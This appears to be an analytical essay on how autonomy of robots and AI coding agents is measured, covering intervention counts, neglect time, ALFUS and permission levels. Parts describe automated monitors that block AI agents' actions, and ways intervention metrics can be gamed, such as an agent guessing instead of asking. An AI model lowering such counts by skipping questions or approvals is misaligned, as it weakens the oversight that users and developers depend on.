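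The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which is the better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. This suggests that people were gradually giving existing models longer tasks, although Claude Code itself was improving during those months.

Reports sometimes confuse a model's horizon with its running time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "could work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like running time. jellyfishresearch forecasts from the growth in METR's horizons that agents will run for 4 hours on a single task by the end of 2026. Neither conclusion follows from a horizon, since a faster model could have a longer horizon and shorter turns.

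### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

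These trends push a count of interventions in opposite directions. Suppose that each turn contains 10 actions and that users without automatic approval have to approve all of them. If approval settings are spread evenly over the turns, 100 turns give:

| In 100 turns | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 800 | 600 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 805 | 609 |

With experienced users, interruptions rise by 80%, but interruptions and approvals combined fall by 24%. The agent therefore appears less autonomous with these users if only interruptions are counted, but more autonomous if approvals are included.

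The share of clock time spent on interventions can give a different answer from the total number of interventions. If an approval takes 1 second and an interruption takes 2 minutes, new users spend about 23 minutes on the interventions in the table and experienced users spend about 28, even though experienced users intervene less often. If an approval takes 10 seconds instead, experienced users would spend less time than new users, so the comparison depends on how carefully people read the requests.

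Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to do this more often. Each of these approvals would count as an intervention in a log, even though the developer may have checked nothing.

Anthropic attributes the two trends to people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user can reject a bad command when asked to approve it, and so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the averages do not show that the people who turned on automatic approval were the ones who interrupted more.

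Experienced users may also have supervised agents differently from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which suggests very heavy use. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions per turn are also hard to compare between new and experienced users, because experienced users may have longer turns. If new users' turns average 1 minute, interrupting 5% of them means 3 interruptions per hour of agent work. If experienced users' turns average 2 minutes, interrupting 9% of them means 2.7 per hour, which is a lower hourly rate despite the higher rate per turn.

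Users also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. These last three groups make up 19% of interruptions and should not be counted as failures.

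How much autonomy an agent gets may depend more on the developer than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but it suggests that an intervention rate measured in one team may not hold for another team using the same agent.

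### Questions from the agent and corrections after a turn

An agent can also stop to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, by contrast, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%.

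The two studies involved different developers and may have defined clarifying questions differently. When Anthropic classified the reasons Claude stopped, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% to request missing credentials or access. A narrower definition of a clarifying question might exclude the last two categories.

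An agent's questions are a poor sign of low autonomy. If a developer asks for a faster login page without saying which of two pages they mean, an agent that asks adds one intervention to the log, while one that guesses adds none until somebody notices it changed the wrong page. A designer could therefore lower the intervention frequency by making the agent guess more. Most developers would probably object. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

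Counting only interruptions misses most corrections, which come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, ten times the interruption rate of 4.5%. Users interrupted or pushed back at about half of all prompts.

The 46% figure is less precise than it looks, because a language model classified the prompts and the boundary between a correction and a next step is vague. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified tasks fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. A developer who asks for a smaller button after seeing a first draft may be correcting a fault, or may only then have decided on the size.

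Reviewing an agent's work takes time even if the developer finds nothing to correct. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. An hour spent reading good code would not increase the interaction time or the number of interventions.

jellyfishresearch tries to measure this involvement as the percentage of each turn during which a person is active, which is close to robot attention demand. The person was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of ordinary ones. Some of this is arithmetic, because 30 seconds of typing is half of a one-minute turn and less than 1% of a one-hour turn. The data also cannot distinguish an interruption from a user adding information.

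### Interventions per session

Anthropic also reports that the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall more convincing as a sign of autonomy, because people could also have intervened less if they had become careless or given up on correcting the agent.

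Interventions per session don't measure frequency, because sessions can vary in length. If the average session had shortened from 60 minutes to 35, the staff would have intervened about 5.7 times an hour, up from 5.4. The success rate covers only the most difficult of four task categories, and Claude determined which tasks belonged in that category and which had succeeded. Anthropic's employees may also have become better at writing instructions over those months.

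An experiment can rule out some of these explanations by running two versions of a system at the same time. *Wink* (2026) describes such a test of a program that watches a coding agent and redirects it when it strays from its instructions. In a production system used by thousands of developers, the program led to a statistically significant drop in engineer interventions per session. A general improvement in developers' skills could not explain the drop, because it would have affected both versions. But the program took over some of the correcting, so the coding agent may have gone wrong just as often with it as without it.

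### Human intervention in AI research

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026).

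The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, as in METR's horizons, so the result does not mean that agents run for hours between interventions. It implies an average of at least half an intervention per successful task, but the true average could be 1 or 20. It also does not show whether the successful tasks would have failed without help. To find out, OpenAI would have to leave some agents alone when a researcher wanted to step in.

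OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting 8 hours as a workday. The fan-out may differ from 3.1 because agents can run overnight and researchers do other work. It would be 3.1 hours of agent work per hour of attention if a researcher spent all 8 hours directing agents, but 12.4 if directing them took only 2 hours.

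In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Like role-based levels for agents, the scale rates how people and AI divide the work, not how often people intervene. A task on which someone stepped in five times could presumably still count as led by Claude if Claude did most of it.

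According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the measurement from internal records, including Slack messages, so the 26% figure is also self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such claims. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

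About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, too many for people to watch each one. Every action first passes through an automated monitor, and Mint reports that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. A count of human interventions would omit blocks made without human involvement, so replacing human supervisors with software would make the agents appear more autonomous even if they behaved the same.

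## Independence from people and other meanings of autonomy

All the measures so far assume that a machine is more autonomous if it needs less from people, but three cases seem to contradict this. A washing machine that runs unattended, a failing robot that nobody checks, and a planetary rover that its controllers rarely contact because contact is slow all get few interventions. Yet hardly anyone would call the washing machine or the failing robot highly autonomous, and the rover's low intervention count may reflect its distance more than its abilities.

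### A washing machine that runs unattended

Suppose a person spends 5 minutes loading and emptying a washing machine, which works by itself for the other 55 minutes of the hour. Its robot attention demand is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%, so it appears slightly more autonomous than robot A, at 10%. This is a problem for the assumption that autonomy is only independence from people, whatever the task.

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, call the washing machine automatic rather than autonomous, because it is fairly independent but its task is simple. Their formula is

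autonomy = *I* × (1 − e^(−*C*/λ)),

where *I* is the machine's independence from 0 to 1, *C* is the complexity of its task and λ is a benchmark complexity. In a fully predictable environment, they define complexity as the number of possible ways to carry out the task.

In an invented example with a benchmark of 1, a washing machine with an independence of 0.95 and a complexity of 0.1 scores 0.09, while a delivery robot with an independence of 0.7 and a complexity of 2 scores 0.61. The order now matches most people's intuition, but the score also depends on what other machines can do. Beernaert and colleagues expect standards of complexity to rise with technology, so that an unchanged machine becomes less autonomous over time. If the benchmark rises to 4, the delivery robot's score falls to 0.28, although it does the same work with the same amount of help.

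A defender of intervention measures can reply that these measures are for comparing machines that do the same task. Used this way, they can detect some of the difference between automatic and autonomous machines. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) mentions a clothes dryer that senses moisture and adapts its heat. A dryer with only a timer also runs unattended, but if it leaves 4 of 10 loads damp, its owner has to restart it 4 times. Counting interventions will show the sensor's advantage, provided that the test includes varied loads and counts damp laundry as a failure.

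Accepting this reply means giving up comparisons between different tasks. That matters, if not to someone choosing a dryer, then to someone who wants to know whether machines in general are becoming more autonomous.

### A rover that is slow to contact

Suppose a rover's controllers can contact it only once a day. The time between interventions is 24 hours whether the rover works all day or gets stuck after 10 minutes. Using intervention frequency to measure autonomy assumes that a machine gets as many interventions as it needs, which may not be true of this rover.

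Some proposed measures wrongly count less contact with people as more autonomy. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) reviews one in which the autonomy score rises as contact time takes up a smaller fraction of mission time. In the simplest version of that formula, halving the contact time doubles the score, so a rover would score twice as high if a faulty antenna cut its daily contact from 20 minutes to 10.

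They also object to an early proposal to judge autonomy by how few commands a machine receives and how little data it sends back for interpretation. They argue that this treats all commands as equally important, and that one command can carry much more information than another. A rover might receive its instructions for a whole day in one long file, which an analyst could count as one intervention or several hundred.

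The rover example is a good objection to intervention frequency but not to neglect time, which is how long a machine can work alone. The defender's best answer is therefore to use neglect time. If the rover makes acceptable progress for 20 hours after each contact, its neglect time is 20 hours. If it gets stuck after 10 minutes, its neglect time is 10 minutes and the rest of the day is wait time.

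Neglect time leaves out the work of preparing a robot's instructions. If five people each spend 8 hours on a rover's daily plan, the rover needs 40 hours of human work for 20 hours of operation, even though they contact it only once a day.

### A failing robot that nobody checks

A machine that gets no help is not necessarily doing its job. If a delivery robot gets stuck behind a door on Friday evening and nobody looks for it until Monday morning, it goes 60 hours without an intervention.

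Beernaert and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that performance is always satisfactory. They acknowledge that a designer could otherwise make any system highly autonomous by giving it wide freedom to decide and removing all interaction with it.

Neglect time includes a performance threshold, so this robot's neglect time ended when it got stuck. Mean time between interventions has no such threshold and would include the whole weekend. But someone has to find out whether the machine met the threshold, either by monitoring it or by checking the results afterwards. Checking whether a parcel arrived is easy, but checking code that a software agent wrote is much harder.

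### The three axes of the ALFUS framework

A defender can answer all three cases by holding the task, the environment and the required performance constant. The claim is then that if two machines do the same job equally well in the same conditions, the one that needs less human attention is more autonomous. The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework instead scores the task and the environment alongside human independence.

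Huang, Messina and colleagues (2004), in *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, explain that different people need different measures. A general deciding whether to deploy unmanned scout vehicles may want a single number from 1 to 10, while test engineers need to know which environments and missions the vehicles must handle. The working group behind ALFUS chose three dimensions, which Huang and Messina (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, call axes or aspects:

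- *Human independence* describes how little the machine relies on people.
- *Mission complexity* covers tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and analysis, and situation awareness.
- *Environmental complexity* describes how difficult the surroundings are.

In *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy*, Huang, Pavek and colleagues (2007) present the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework as a way to analyse how much autonomy a robot needs and evaluate how well it performs. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test results into one level, rather than a test itself.

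The axes separate the washing machine from the rover, because both score high on human independence but only the rover has a difficult task and environment. They help less with the other two problems. The rover still scores too high on human independence if testers base the score on how often people contact it. The stuck robot also keeps its high score unless performance counts too. In another paper on the framework, Huang, Messina and Albus add a set of quality factors, which could solve the stuck robot problem if the factors include success at the task.

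With three axes, it is no longer clear which of two robots is more autonomous. These scores out of 10 are invented:

| | Human independence | Task | Environment | Equal weights | Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Farm robot | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The farm robot ranks higher with equal weights, but the hospital robot does if human independence gets 60% of the weight. No experiment can show which weights are right, so the general's single number depends partly on the preferences of whoever chose the weights.

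The axes also affect each other. Crandall's point-to-point robots had a much shorter neglect time in complex mazes than in simple ones, so they had no single level of independence from people to combine with the other scores. A buyer would learn more from a table of neglect times in different environments than from an average of the three axes.

Another approach measures independence relative to changes in the environment. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, describes a 2021 proposal by Meakin that subtracts the number of supervisor interactions from the number of environmental changes, then divides by the number of changes. A machine that has 10 interactions during 100 changes scores 90%. For the same number of interactions, a machine scores higher when its surroundings change more, but the formula counts a closed road and a passing pedestrian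 equally.

Gyagenda and Roth claim that ALFUS characterizes neither tasks nor environments and that its metrics lack the quantitative interpretation needed for mathematical analysis. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the second volume of NIST's framework, which has a chapter on tasks and another on environments. The second is more plausible, because task complexity has no natural unit comparable to minutes of human attention.

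### Six forms of autonomy and the studies of trust

Some disagreements about autonomy may arise because people use the word for several properties. In their 2024 taxonomy, Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms of autonomy. The last column shows how many of the 235 papers that defined autonomy used each form, and a paper could use more than one.

| Form | What it describes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
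| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far the person and the robot both take part intentionally | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or learns | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How far it can act physically, such as by moving freely or recharging itself | 4 |
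| Intentional | How far it pursues a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

Intervention counts measure operational autonomy. A washing machine has a lot of operational autonomy but little non-deterministic autonomy, because its programme fixes what it will do. Kim and colleagues also describe a robot that wanders around with no goal, which has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. They acknowledge it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. One possibility is to count the "if" statements in a robot's code, but the code would still determine what the robot does.

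The taxonomy also treats human and robot involvement as separate quantities. This solves the problem with Yanco and Drury's percentages, because both quantities can be high at the same time, as they can be for a robotic wheelchair and its user.

Kim and colleagues use the distinction to explain why greater autonomy led to more trust in a robot in one study and less in another. They suggest that the first study appears to measure how little people intervened, and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. People might well welcome a robot that needs less help but be uneasy about one that makes more decisions.

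This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on two studies that also differ in other ways. The study that found more trust examined exercise robots that adapt to their users, and the other was a qualitative field study of people's reactions to a robot in a public place. Someone who has chosen to exercise with a robot may trust it more than a passer-by would, whatever form of autonomy it has. A better test would vary the amount of human help and the robot's apparent reasoning separately, with the same robot and the same kind of participant.

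### Goodrich's later account

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time as their basic measure of a robot's autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz don't use it in their 2021 paper. They start from what a robot's algorithm can achieve, and they separate the robot's capability from how much it relies on others, two attributes that many earlier definitions combine.

They define three quantities:

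- *Behaviour potential* is the set of all courses of events that the robot's algorithm could produce within a time limit, from any starting state.
- *Success potential* is the part of that set in which the robot reaches its goal, and its size indicates the robot's capability.
- *Fulfillment* is the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential, and it shows how little the robot needs help.

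Their example of a thermostat with an air conditioner is similar to the washing machine. If the thermostat only has to keep a room at or below a set temperature and its air conditioner is powerful enough, it always succeeds, so its fulfillment is 1. But it can do very little, so its behaviour potential is small. It is autonomous in the sense of needing no human input, but not in the sense of being able to produce many interesting behaviours.

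Goodrich and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid with walls. When the robot was allowed 40 moves and 60% of them went in an unintended direction, it never reached the goal in 50 runs, giving a fulfillment of 0. When it was allowed 60 moves and only 10% went wrong, it succeeded every time. The two conditions also differed in how much the robot's planning valued distant rewards. Fulfillment therefore depends on the environment and the deadline as well as the robot, just as neglect time depends on the maze and the threshold.

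Unlike neglect time, fulfillment measures the share of goals a robot reaches without help. Robot A made 30 deliveries in its ten-hour shift and needed 6 rescues. If each rescue was on a different delivery, and the deliveries were typical of those it might have to make, its fulfillment is about 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The figure would be the same whether a rescue took a minute or an hour. Time matters only as a deadline for reaching the goal, so fulfillment does not measure how much of an operator's day the robot takes up.

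Their definition of levels is also strict. One robot has a higher level of autonomy than another only if it succeeds in every situation where the other does, and in at least one more. They tested three sets of rules for choosing moves, here called X, Y and Z, in 50 runs on the error-prone grid. X reached the goal in every run that Y did and in some others, so it had a higher level than Y. Z succeeded only twice, but one of those successes was in a run where both X and Y failed. X therefore does not have a higher level than Z, although it succeeded far more often. Most pairs of real robots probably couldn't be ranked this way, since almost any robot can do something that another can't.

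The 2021 paper departs most from neglect time, the 2003 measure, in how it treats human help. Under neglect time, a robot driven by joystick has almost no autonomy. In the 2021 paper, a robot that can reach more goals with a person's help has a higher level of autonomy than it has alone. The person's own level falls because attending to the robot leaves less attention for other goals.

This is the same trade-off that underlies robot attention demand, but measured in goals instead of minutes. Goodrich and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that cannot do everything alone. The robot succeeds most often if it asks a person before acting, but the person and robot together achieve most if it acts first and reports afterwards, because this leaves the person freer. They chose the example's values for illustration and did not measure them.

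Help can also come from other machines. In one simulation of robots that tell their neighbours where a goal is, about 45% of a 50-robot swarm reached the goal, and the percentage was higher in swarms of 100 and 200. With one obstacle for every five robots, the percentage instead fell as swarm size increased, from about 20% in the smallest swarm to a few percent in the largest. No person intervened in either case, so every robot would count as completely independent if measured by interventions, even though each robot's success depended heavily on the others.

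### Goodhart's law and intervention counts

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gyagenda and Roth apply this criticism to California's disengagement rate, because a company can lower it by choosing when, where and in what weather to test. They say mean time and mean distance between interventions are also targets and easy to manipulate.

The charge is correct about what companies could do. These are some ways to reduce the number of interventions:

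| Change | Effect | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Test on easy roads in good weather | The machine is no better | Separate results for each type of road and weather |
| Tell safety drivers to wait longer | Testing becomes riskier | Near misses and hard braking |
| Remove approval steps | The machine carries out more bad plans | Rescues and failed tasks |
| Have a software agent guess instead of asking | It does more of the wrong work | Corrections after it finishes |
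| Fix the most common cause of trouble | The machine becomes more capable | Fewer interventions on an unchanged test |

The measure should reward only the last change. Dividing interventions by hours or miles doesn't stop the others from improving the score. Most of them can also lower the share of clock time spent on interventions, and so can an operator who hurries.

Gyagenda and Roth argue from what companies could do, without showing that any company did it. Goodhart's law also applies only if someone benefits from a good figure. A company has a strong reason to cheat if investors compare its miles per disengagement with a rival's, but an engineering team has little reason to if it counts interventions to find out where its robot gets stuck.

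Gyagenda and Roth claim, without testing this, that their own metrics do not have this weakness. They list the capabilities a task requires and calculate two ratios for each. Reliability is the error variance that the requirements allow divided by the machine's actual variance, and responsiveness is the allowed response time divided by the actual one. A machine must score at least 1 on both.

A company could also manipulate these scores. Gyagenda and Roth suggest that manufacturers or regulators could set the requirements, such as keeping a car to within 4% or 20% of the lane's width. The looser tolerance is 5 times as wide, so it allows 25 times the variance and makes the same car's reliability score 25 times as high. Testing on straight, dry roads would also raise the score by reducing the actual variance, just as it reduces disengagements.

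How easily a measure can be manipulated depends mostly on who controls the test. An intervention count is fairly hard to manipulate if an independent tester chooses the routes and decides what counts as success. If the manufacturer does both, measures of reliability and responsiveness are no harder to manipulate than an intervention count. Publishing the number of failed tasks beside the number of interventions also helps, because most ways of reducing interventions without improving the machine will increase failures.

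### Permission and need

Even with a fair test, a machine may get help because its design requires it to ask, not because it would fail otherwise. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability, and defines five levels by the role of the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and decisions, and calls on the agent for support |
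| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and removes obstacles that stop the agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

These levels describe what an agent has permission to do. A very capable agent is at a low level if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background without supervision has high autonomy.

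An agent's design can require more interventions than the agent needs, or allow fewer. If a capable agent has to request approval 50 times an hour and its user always agrees, it has 50 interventions an hour but may need none of them. An agent at level 5 can fail repeatedly and still have no interventions, because its design gives the user no way to help.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the levels don't indicate how often an agent involves its user. A difference in level also doesn't always matter much in practice. The essay compares a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval, and concludes that their risks are similar.

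Companies and regulators deciding what to allow are still right to specify permission, because a designer can set it before the agent does any work. The essay proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. How much help the agent needs is a separate question. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often.

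To find an agent's level, the essay proposes an "assisted evaluation", which comes closer to measuring need:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help.
2. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who only gives approvals and removes obstacles.
3. The user becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches the threshold.
4. The least involvement that was enough determines the agent's level.

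This procedure addresses the problem of the failing robot, because an agent cannot earn a high level by failing alone. But it also makes the level depend on capability, and the essay was meant to keep the two separate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks alone, 90% with approvals and 96% with regular feedback. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 80%, level 4 if it is 90% and level 3 if it is 95%, although its permissions stay the same.
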